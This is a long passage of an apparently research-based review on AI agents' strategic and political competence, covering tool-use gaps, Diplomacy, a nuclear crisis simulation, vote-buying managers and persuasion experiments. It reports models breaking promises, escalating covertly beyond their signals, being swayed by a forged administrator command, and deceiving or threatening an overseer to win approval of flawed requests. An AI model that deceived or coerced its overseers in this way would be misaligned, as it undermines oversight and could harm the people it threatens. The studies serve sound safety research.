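Models trained on examples of the rule in play came close to the rule's own performance. When software made a model try every button once at the start, its results also improved greatly, without further training. Models seem to use payoffs sensibly once they have them, but seem to have more trouble choosing something unfamiliar. If that holds for the builder's agent, a supervisor could fix much of the problem by ordering it to write to Clark once.

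### Deciding whether to use a tool

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested 18 models, most of them much newer than Gemma2, on 1,076 tasks. Some tasks need an outside tool, such as a source of live weather data. Others, such as translation, need none, and mixed tasks have parts of both kinds. The researchers measured knowing by asking each model which tools a task required, without letting it do the task. They measured acting by giving the model the task normally and recording which tools it used. The table shows selected results as percentages of tasks.

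| Tasks | Model | Judged and acted correctly | Judged correctly, acted wrongly | Judged wrongly, acted correctly | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed | Qwen3-235B, standard | 53 | 44 | 1 | 2 |
| Tool needed | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 92 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Tool needed | DeepSeek-R1 | 51 | 45 | 1 | 3 |
| Mixed | GPT-4o | 1 | 5 | 5 | 89 |
| Mixed | GPT-5 | 8 | 74 | 1 | 17 |
| Mixed | GPT-5.5 | 14 | 57 | 1 | 28 |
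| No tool needed | Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | 6 | 23 | 15 | 56 |
| No tool needed | Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 3 | 42 | 8 | 47 |

Li and colleagues calculate the knowing-doing gap by taking the share of tasks that a model judged correctly but acted on wrongly, and subtracting the share that it judged wrongly but acted on correctly. On tasks that needed a tool, the gap for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B was 42.58 points in the standard version and 1.96 in the version that reasons before acting. The two versions also had different post-training, so reasoning at the time of the task may not explain the whole difference. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before acting too, but its gap was 44.51 points.

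On mixed tasks, GPT-4o had a gap of zero and GPT-5 had a gap of 72.55 points, mostly because GPT-5 judged more of the tasks correctly. GPT-4o rarely judged them correctly, and when it did, it acted wrongly about as often as GPT-5 (86% of the time, compared with 90%). A developer who improved only what a model knows could widen its gap in the same way.

A wrong action in this benchmark can also be harmless. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often called tools on tasks that needed none, yet it completed 96% of those tasks. An unnecessary lookup wastes time and money but may not cause a mistake.

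Li and colleagues measured knowing and acting in separate runs, so a model that judged correctly when asked might never have considered the question while working. Gemma2, by contrast, had its scores in its context when it chose a button. An agent that never considers the question might need only a reminder, but one that has already written down the answer needs to learn to follow it.

### Information that is present but unused

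An agent that walks into a wall may not have noticed the wall, or it may have noticed and walked into it anyway. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by examining the internals of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. At every step, the model received a text description of the whole 9 × 9 grid, in which it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal.

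The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal signals, to estimate the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They then inferred from the model's moves how much it valued being in each situation. They defined the belief-action gap as the difference in value between the best move for the situation the probes had read and the move the model made. Across 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. These figures are in units of inferred value, so they cannot be compared with the percentages above.

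The picture that the probes read from the model became vaguer after it reasoned. In situations new to the probes, they identified the model's exact position 35% of the time before it reasoned and 13% afterwards. Its moves nevertheless became more consistent with that picture, which suggests that the model's problem was partly in using information it already had.

Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about its surroundings. In three cases it correctly reported that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen. During its reasoning, the model sometimes switched from favouring a good move to a bad one. In 66 of 161 such switches, it still answered all six questions about its current situation correctly.

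The estimates have serious limits. A probe can find information that the network never uses. The inferred values predicted only 29% of moves in new situations before reasoning and 45% after. Guessing among four directions would give 25%. The figure of 0.467 was therefore calculated from a poor estimate of the model's goals, and some of the later fall may come from a better estimate. The study covers one fairly small model in one layout. The three collisions do not depend on the probes, but the researchers offer them only as illustrations.

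A further experiment tested whether written reasoning drives action. The researchers took part of the model's reasoning from one decision and inserted it into another where the model had moved differently. The model then gave a probability of 60–67% to the move that matched the inserted reasoning and 13–17% to its original move. Even adding one sentence that claimed the model's second choice was correct often changed its preference. It did so every time when the model had given less than 70% to the move it would eventually make, and 62.5% of the time when it had given that move at least 95%.

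These results count against Broersen's claim that what a chatbot can state is never the basis for what it does. They also show that a false sentence in the reasoning can change what the agent does. If the builder's agent read in a letter that Clark never approves anything and copied that claim into its notes, it might avoid writing to her despite having a good reason to.

### Using what one knows about another person

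A similar gap appears when models reason about people. SimpleToM, a test that Yuling Gu and colleagues published in 2024, uses short stories in which somebody lacks an important fact. In one, a shopper takes a can of crisps to the till without knowing that the crisps inside are mouldy. Models of the time could usually identify that she did not know this. They were much worse at predicting that she would pay for the can, and worse still at judging whether paying was reasonable. Including a model's earlier answer about what she knew in the prompt improved its predictions considerably.

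Political work constantly requires this step. The agent might know that Clark has not seen the latest site plan and still read her objection to the old plan as hostility. It would then try to bypass her when it only needed to send her the new plan. The results from 2024 are a poor guide to how often current models make this mistake, but they show that a correct answer to a question about somebody's beliefs is weak evidence that a model will use that answer.

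### Whether the gap will last

If training on text itself caused the gap between judgement and action, better models should still show it however they are trained. Li and colleagues' results for newer models give this view some support, since GPT-5.5 still acted wrongly in 81% of the mixed tasks it had judged correctly. Reasoning also sometimes widened the gap. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned, it recognised more often that it needed no tool, but it used one anyway in most of those cases.

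The evidence that inadequate training causes the gap is stronger. The gap nearly vanished for one version of Qwen on one kind of task, which could not happen if a permanent barrier separated knowledge from action. Gemma2's actions matched the rule more closely after practice or good examples, with no change to the network's basic design. More room to reason also helped. When Schmied and colleagues let the smallest model write twice as much text before each press, training raised its performance to about that of the trained model with over four times as many parameters.

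But training that closes the gap on one task may do little to close it on another. Schmied and colleagues trained on 512 sets of buttons and tested on new sets of the same kind, leaving open how well the skill would transfer if the number of buttons or the pattern of payoffs changed. Developers can generate and score such games far more easily than dealings with officials, so an agent could learn to try unfamiliar buttons but still write only to the same two people.

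### From buttons to power

None of these tasks concerns power, so extending the results to it is an inference. The argument for extending them is that the failures occurred even in simple settings with clear goals, where acting on a correct judgement should have been easy. Crisis simulations, in which models have identified a danger and then ignored it, are closer to politics.

The gap between judgement and action is also harder to recognise when the action would give the system more power. Gemma2's task was to earn as much as it could, so when it passed over the best button, it plainly failed to follow its own calculation. Suppose the builder's agent notes that access to the town hall's internal calendar would show it when each official is least busy, but does not ask for access. It may have failed to act on what it knows, or it may be showing the restraint its developers trained into it,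 and a log of its actions would look the same either way.

Testers could distinguish restraint from a knowing-doing gap by changing what the agent is allowed to do. In some trials, the town hall would invite applicants to request calendar access, and the builder would tell the agent to use any help available. An agent that asked for access only in those trials would be showing restraint in the others. If it noted that the calendar would help but never asked for access, even in those trials, a knowing-doing gap would be the better explanation.

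## Evidence from strategy games and simulated institutions

Researchers have also tested models in games where several players compete and can talk to one another. As in politics, rivals in these games can watch a player, guess what the player is planning and change course, which the buttons in a bandit task can't do.

### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War and compete for supply centres, the territories that sustain armies and fleets. They negotiate, often in private, then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. A unit can rarely capture a defended territory without support from a second unit, so players need allies, but no rule makes them keep their promises.

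Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in the game Diplomacy in 2022. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes how it combined a fairly small language model with planning algorithms and extensive training on human games. The paper also cites a 2024 analysis which found that Cicero succeeded mainly through better strategy and much less through better communication. Cicero is therefore weak evidence about what a model can learn about power from ordinary text.

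Duffy and colleagues tested chat models without any such additions. Their software described the board in words and listed every legal order. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. The tested model earned a point for each year it survived up to 1925 and a point for each supply centre it held at the end, plus a bonus for winning early. A model that survived to 1925 with only France's three starting centres would score 28.

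OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, and Google's small Gemma 3 12B came last with 29.4, so it had hardly expanded. Larger models generally did better, though a Llama model with 70 billion parameters outscored a Qwen model with 235 billion, 38.1 to 35.4. All the models faced weak opponents, so the scores don't show how they would do against experienced human players.

The models also made elementary mistakes. The game software rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders as invalid, even though the prompt listed the valid ones. Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, ordered its units to stay where they were 58.9% of the time. That share fell to 24.1% after the researchers rewrote the prompt three times, urging more aggression each time. In the final version, they told the model that holding still never wins and compared its units to conquistadors. With that prompt, Devstral-Small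 won nine games out of ten as France, up from three.

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too little text about Diplomacy strategy. But it takes no specialist knowledge to see that armies must move to conquer Europe, and Mistral-Small could probably have said so if asked. The advice that won the extra games came from the people who wrote the prompt, whereas a strategically aware player would have worked it out from the board.

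### Promises and persuasion among the powers

The researchers also tracked the promises that four of the models made while playing France in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises and another judged whether the next set of orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises on average and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. The table shows the rates for each kind of promise.

| Model | Stay neutral | Defend or not attack | Attack together | Support another's unit |
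|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues think the models understood the strategic disadvantages of keeping a promise, because they broke the promises that would have limited their freedom most. But some promises may have been broken through incompetence rather than strategy. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, but supporting an ally takes a correctly written order, and the models rarely wrote support orders and often got them wrong. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Each model kept a private diary during the game, which researchers could check for plans to break a promise the model was about to make.

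In a separate experiment, a model played Turkey, and Mistral-Small played all the other powers, which regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model had one round of negotiation to improve its standing, using a method the researchers assigned. Lies and sincere apologies worked markedly better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and a forged administrator's command ordering the reader to obey succeeded 31% of the time. Success meant only that another power stopped listing Turkey as an enemy, and that power might still have attacked. The researchers supplied the forged command, a tactic that works only on software and that history books don't teach.

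Good relations did not clearly help players win. o3 stayed on much better terms with the other powers than Kimi-K2 did, but it scored only 0.65 points more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers banned negotiation, o3's lead grew to 3.1 points. They suggest that a player with many friends hesitates to take its friends' territory.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next action. It then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which did not have to match the signal.

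The models had 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw a description of each action but not the score Payne gave it, which ranged from −95 to 1000. Both sides acted at the same time. Occasionally an accident replaced a nuclear-level choice with an action up to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew the change was accidental.

In games against the other two models, Claude won all six that were open-ended but only two of the six with deadlines. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of its eight games with deadlines. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but once it moved into the lower nuclear options, it went beyond its signals 70% of the time. Opponents could see Claude's signals and actions from the previous five turns but did not adapt. GPT-5.2 signalled and showed restraint in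 open-ended games, and its rivals took advantage.

In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 used the same reputation to surprise its opponents. In one game, after 18 turns of comparative restraint, it chose to launch several nuclear strikes, and an accident escalated this to all-out war. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in the tournament, and it did so once.

Payne attributes GPT-5.2's change mainly to the deadlines, but the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. One prompt said that whoever struck first would probably survive, and another said that defeat would destroy the country's political system. GPT-5.2 may have responded more to those threats than to the deadlines. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two, but he thinks time pressure is the likelier cause because the models behaved fairly consistently across scenarios. Running each story with and without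 its deadline would show how much the deadline mattered.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The most accommodating action any of them took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in.

A simpler explanation is that the rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The scenarios also included warnings that backing down would bring disaster, such as allies defecting one after another. A model playing to win had little reason to concede. Claude's victories in open-ended games may also have required less strategy than they seem to. Payne could estimate how much strategy they required by entering a short script that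 always goes one step above the opponent's last action. To learn whether models can make concessions, he would need a crisis in which conceding something is advantageous.

### Forecasts of restraint after a warning

In several games, a model described a danger but forecast that it would not happen. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to beating GPT-5.2. It wrote that desperation might overcome its opponent's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but forecast only a demonstration, such as a test explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened major cities with nuclear attack, and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but forecast one more threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, and an accident turned it into an all-out attack.

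Payne concludes that Gemini identified the danger but could not factor it into its forecast. This resembles the knowing-doing gap, except that the failure is between two judgements rather than between knowledge and action.

But the two judgements may not conflict. The models had to forecast a single action. If Gemini thought there was a 40% chance of another threat, a 30% chance of a strategic strike and a 30% chance of something milder, it was right to forecast a threat and to mention the strike. Its mistake would have been to choose an action that made sense only if no strike was coming. Payne asked the models how confident they were in their forecasts, but a probability for every option would show whether they had dismissed the danger.

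Claude's error is harder to excuse. Game theorists have long known that a reputation loses much of its value near the end of a game, because a player has few turns left in which to benefit from it. GPT-5.2's past restraint was therefore a poor guide to what it would do one turn before the deadline. Claude could very probably have explained this principle if asked, but it did not apply it in the game and instead took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve.

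### When the agent holds the office

In Diplomacy and the crisis game, the model acts for a state and has no army or cities of its own, so good play shows that it knows something about power in general. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying the agent's own power. In its Hierarchical Game, an agent can win and hold an office with authority over other agents.

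Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The software multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token an agent contributes returns 0.32 tokens to that agent and 1.6 to the group. If everyone contributes everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If one agent keeps its 20 while the others contribute theirs, it ends with 45.6. Each agent's prompt includes an instruction to maximise its own earnings.

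One agent is the manager, and only it sees what each of the others contributed. It can spend tokens to punish or reward them, and each token it spends takes three from the other agent or gives it three. In most versions, the agents elect a manager every five rounds, after speeches and private messages. The researchers tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and much older ones such as GPT-4o and Grok 3.

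Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok contributed in only 16% of rounds without a manager, and in every round once a manager could punish it. However, the groups with managers could also talk. In another experiment, the agents could talk but had no manager, and talking alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5% to 95%. The threat of punishment therefore explains little of the change.

Managers did not always use their powers either. The researchers tested six combinations in which a manager ran on one model and its four workers on another, and recorded no punishments or rewards in any of them. How often workers contributed depended mainly on which model they ran on. Claude workers contributed in every round even when managed by Qwen, the least cooperative model, though they gave only half their tokens.

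In one pair of conditions, the researchers compared unpaid managers with managers who earned a salary of five tokens a round. The table shows the number of private messages per 100 agent turns that the researchers classified as offers of a deal.

| Model | No salary | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
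| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

An agent that planned ahead would have reason to behave this way. A manager has its own vote and needs two more for a majority of five. It could pay two supporters one token each per round, so that each would have three tokens and the manager would keep three of its five. Without a salary, the same bargain would cost the manager two tokens a round. This is a small-scale example of selectorate theory, and unlike the finance ministry's budget system, the agent has its own money to reward supporters.

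There are several reasons for caution. The rules told agents that candidates could send private deal messages, so the models did not think of this themselves. Seyedin and colleagues define a deal as a reward in exchange for a vote, but one of their examples, a proposal from Qwen that both agents contribute ten tokens, does not mention votes. They have not checked their classification of deals against human judgement. Agents honoured only 18% of the deals whose outcomes the researchers could trace.

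The results also vary widely between runs. The researchers twice tested groups of a single model with no manager and no communication. DeepSeek contributed in 64% of rounds in one experiment and 97% in the other, while Gemini fell from 96% to 55.5%. Given differences this large, Grok's rise from 0 to 1.4 deals could easily be noise. The increases for Qwen and Gemini are better evidence, though the researchers do not report how much those increases varied.

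### Why managers kept winning elections

In groups where all five agents ran on the same model, the first elected manager won every later election, 27 in all. Seyedin and colleagues describe this as extreme incumbency bias and compare it with leaders who stay too long in human institutions.

Voters choosing at random would have kept the incumbent about one time in five, so luck does not explain the result. Simple agreement among copies does not explain it either, because the votes went to several candidates and the incumbent won with the largest share. An incumbent that votes for itself needs only one other supporter to win if the remaining three votes go to different candidates.

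A clever private message could have won that one supporter, which would be strategy. But copies of a model have little reason to replace a manager with another copy, which would probably manage in the same way. They may also share a preference for the incumbent or for a particular agent's label. The researchers do not publish the vote counts. The elections come from games where the manager had no salary, so the rise in deals that followed the salary can't explain the election results.

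Similarity among copies does not fully explain why incumbents won, because they also won 44 of 48 elections in groups of different models, where the challengers did differ. However, nearly every agent in these groups contributed in nearly every round, so voters had little reason to want a change. In the other four elections, the post of manager passed between Grok and Claude.

Experimenters could distinguish between these explanations with a scripted manager that punishes the most generous workers and sends no messages. If agents kept re-electing it, their votes would reflect inertia. If they removed it but kept an equally bad manager that could campaign privately, the campaigning would be the likely reason the second manager stayed.

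### Influence between agents at work

An AI agent that needs wider permissions may soon have to ask another agent for them. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo et al., 2026) tested whether models can sway the agent that decides. One agent sought approval for a plan, a piece of code or a research report, and another checked the request against written rules. Every request had a flaw that justified rejection. The researchers told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the approval rate with the rate in runs without that instruction.

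Instructions to deceive raised approvals by about 31 percentage points on average, instructions to persuade by 19, and instructions to coerce by 6. Part of each increase comes from the design, because the agent could retry after a rejection in these runs but had only one chance in the others. The methods also overlapped, since 57% of conversations in the persuasion runs contained a false claim even though the researchers had told the agent not to invent facts.

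To test coercion, Smith and colleagues gave the agent tools that could disrupt the overseer's work or put a named person at risk of financial harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every conversation, while the Claude models almost never did. The threats seem to have achieved little, since Claude Opus 4.6 won approval as often as Kimi, 18% of the time. When overseers rejected a request after a threat, they pointed out the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that it hadn't affected their decision.

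In another test, two agents negotiated the time of a meeting for their users. An agent told to persuade got its preferred time in 36% of runs, up from 3%, but another 35% ended with no meeting, most often because it had turned down a compromise. On average it did hardly better than an agent that negotiated fairly. An agent told to deceive got its preferred time in 70% of runs, and only 13% ended without a deal. The persuaders could sway the other side but judged poorly when to settle, which is part of strategic competence.

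The researchers chose both the goal and the method, so these results show only what the agents can do when told to. An agent ordered to deceive doesn't need to have worked out that approval would give it more power.

### Role-play, recalled theory or planning

In the crisis game, the models wrote like Cold War strategists, which has three possible explanations. They may have been role-playing, writing what a leader like the one in the prompt would say and do. They may have been recalling theory, applying maxims they had read, such as that a threat works only if the other side believes it. Or they may have been planning, choosing actions because they predicted those actions would serve their goals.

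The games show clear evidence of role-play. Payne gave each leader a biography, describing one as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. On the first turn of one game, Claude, playing that leader, wrote that its unpredictable reputation would keep the opponent guessing. Claude had not done anything yet, so the reputation can only have come from the biography.

Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in each role. This shows that the biographies did not fully determine the models' behavior, but models with different styles could still all have been acting out a character.

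Some of the theory that models appear to use may also come from the prompt. In two scenarios, one state was rising and the other declining, and the prompt told the rising state that this was its moment. Models in every such game wrote about seizing a fleeting opportunity, which Payne counts as strong support for the theory that rising powers take risks. But Claude once justified a nuclear threat by citing the instruction that the chance might not come again.

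Role-play can still be skilled and harmful. An actor playing a grandmaster would need good moves to win a chess tournament, and a model that beats capable opponents in character must likewise have some way of finding good moves. Companies also use prompts to give their agents roles. By Carlsmith's standard, an agent would be strategically aware if it played a shrewd official so well that an observer could predict its behavior only by treating it as one.

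It is hard to remove the characters completely. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated community of 25 agents with no explicitly assigned roles. The agents chose where to work, could share resources or attack one another, and had to consume resources every day to stay in the simulation. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or weaken particular values, and report that some of these changes led agents to deceive others and seek power. But a prompt that tells an agent to care about power still gives it part of a character.

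Changing one part of the crisis game at a time would be more informative. The table shows how a model's behavior should change under each explanation.

| Change to the game | If it was role-play | If it was recalled theory | If it was planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the bold leader as timid | Milder actions | Little change | Little change |
| Keep the story, but let restraint gain territory | Little change | Little change | Milder actions, once the results show that they pay |
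| Keep the rules, but describe a contest between two shops over prices | Different actions, to suit a shopkeeper | Different actions, since nuclear strategy no longer seems relevant | Much the same actions |

Real models probably mix all three, so the results would show how much each contributes. The second change is the most useful because it puts the consequences of an action in conflict with both the character and the books. In Payne's design, each model reads its own forecast before it acts, so an experimenter could also replace a forecast of restraint with a forecast of attack. If the action stayed the same, the forecast was not guiding it.

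Seyedin and colleagues' salary experiment already resembles the second change, because it changed the payoff while keeping the story nearly the same. Several models' behavior changed with the payoff, which is the best evidence for planning in these games. The result is still ambiguous, because many books describe politicians making deals to win well-paid posts, and a model that only recalled them would also have made more deals.

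Lowering the manager's salary would make it possible to tell whether an agent was planning or repeating what it had read about paid office. If the manager earned one token a round instead of five, giving two supporters a token each would cost more than the salary. An agent that was planning should then offer fewer or cheaper deals, while one repeating what it had read would probably go on offering the same ones.

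## Evidence from persuasion experiments

Nearly all the players in those games were language models, so the games give little evidence about influence over people. Persuasion experiments give much more, because researchers have tested models in more than 100,000 conversations with people. They also show most clearly how social knowledge learned from text can become influence, since the model can use only words.

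Suppose a town is holding a referendum on building a tram line, and the campaign in favour uses an AI agent to text voters. If the agent changes a voter's mind, the campaign has gained a little power, but the agent has not necessarily gained any.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, a participant rates her agreement with a statement such as "The town should build the tram line" from 0 to 100. She then chats for about ten minutes with a model instructed to persuade her, and rates the statement again. Other participants, chosen at random, have no persuasive conversation, and in many studies they chat with a model about something neutral, such as cats and dogs. If both groups start at an average of 45, and the average rises to 57 after talking about trams and 46 after talking about pets, the effect is 11 points. The comparison removes any change caused only by answering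 the same question twice.

An effect of 11 points could come from small shifts by everyone or large shifts by a few people, so it does not show that 11% of voters changed sides.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind with 76,977 British adults. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. The table shows how much several changes added to the effect.

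| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| Picking each reply with a reward model, for open models | 2.3 |
| Picking each reply with a reward model, for commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The reward model was a second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would persuade the listener. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the developer's post-training were 3.5 points apart, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing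 power. A good deal of a chatbot's persuasiveness therefore comes from what developers do after the initial training on text.

Tailoring messages to each person added little in these experiments, although many people had feared that AI would persuade by targeting individual weaknesses. The researchers gave some models a participant's age, politics and stated reasons for her view, and no method of using this information added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller pair of studies, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

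More surprisingly, models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, while models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved them 8.3. Two techniques that political scientists have studied closely did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. The models' training text had given them plenty of facts to argue with, but they did not use those facts as well as they could have when left to choose their own approach.

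GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers counted the checkable claims in the conversations. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Across all conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and for 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share fell as models became more persuasive. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its accuracy dropped from 78% to 62%. David Rand, who worked on the study, explained to Science News that a chatbot asked for many facts eventually runs out of good ones (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have helped persuade people. A Llama model told to invent information made more false claims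 than one told to use real facts, but was no more persuasive.

### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with expert human persuaders. They ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinion by about 12.9 points. The human persuaders' results are in the table.

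| Persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, and each did about eight hours of paid research. The best persuader in each skilled group won £1,000. In the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual people was higher than the average for AI.

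The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, and showed them what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, the debaters wrote longer messages with more facts. They gained about one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

In the last experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers had mostly worked face to face, where they could use skills that are hard to write down, such as reading a person's expression, but they could not use those skills in a text chat.

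Researchers also told the AI which persuasion strategies to use. In the first three experiments, its prompt specified the information strategy that had worked best in the 2025 study. In the donation experiment, the prompt told it to explain what a gift would achieve, which earlier research had found effective. Experiments with tens of thousands of participants had identified these strategies. The results therefore show how persuasive a model is when researchers tell it what works, and they are weaker evidence that a model could have worked this out from the text it was trained on.

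### Where the advantage comes from

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test whether this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the models write about as much as a debater and wait about as long before replying. These models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The slower, briefer AI made 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants also rated it about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only 7 points lower for how well it understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted the effect on opinion very closely.

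This is good evidence that the AI won mainly by supplying more information, but it does not prove that the number of claims is what persuades, because a limit of about 50 words also leaves less room to explain a claim or answer an objection. The number of claims also does not fully explain the tie. The reported figures imply that the coached debaters made only about five checkable claims in a conversation. The limited AI made more than twice as many and did no better, so the debaters may have used each claim more effectively.

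The AI performed as a debater with a perfect memory and very fast typing would, and these results show little sign of special psychological cunning. If it had been exploiting a hidden weakness in how people think, one might expect it to beat the debaters even in short messages, but it did not.

Other experiments suggest that the information has to be relevant as well as plentiful. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why, then had a model argue against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version, but by only 3.8 when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument and it turned to stories and appeals to empathy. Telling the model to be brief halved its output and removed a third of its claims, but did not detectably weaken the effect. In a second experiment,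 a single message that answered the person's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

These results and the debaters' results can both hold if each extra claim adds less persuasion than the one before. Even the brief model made about 18 claims per conversation, more than the AI that tied with the debaters. Conspiracy theories may also be easier to argue against than ordinary policies, because one well-chosen fact can remove someone's main reason for believing them.

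The volume of information may also explain why an earlier comparison found no advantage for AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements and a teacher's video about his students. The prompts told the chatbot to build rapport and show compassion, as canvassers do. The chatbot typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, about as many as the 2026 models wrote in one message. The 2026 models were also newer, so length may not be the only reason.

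### From opinions to votes

Changing people's minds about an election is harder, because they have usually heard a lot about the candidates already. A study in *Nature* in December 2025 tested chatbots on voters in three countries. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that 2,306 people in the American part said whether they preferred Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and then talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two. According to Science News, Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump after about six minutes with a chatbot that supported him, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. The shift was roughly ten points in Canada and Poland. The chatbots rarely changed how anyone planned to vote.

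Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that chatbots were less persuasive when they were not allowed to use evidence. This agrees with the experiments on policies. The largest shift came in a separate test on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics in Massachusetts. A vote on a tram line is probably more like that measure than like a presidential race, since few voters will have settled views on it.

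The effects also fade. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that 57% of their chatbots' effect remained after five weeks. In the debaters' study, which had the longest follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had given more to Save the Children after talking to Claude were no more generous than the others when they got a new bonus four and a half months later.

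Reaching people is a further obstacle, because participants in experiments are paid to talk. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5,000 of the town's 100,000 voters agree to chat with the tram campaign's agent, and it wins over 15 of every 100, or 750 in total. If only a seventh of those 750 still supported the tram on polling day, the campaign would gain about 107 votes. An effect that is large in an experiment can therefore be small across a town. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting the voter to talk, compared with $100 by traditional methods, but that campaigns could expand the traditional methods much more easily.

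### From opinions to actions

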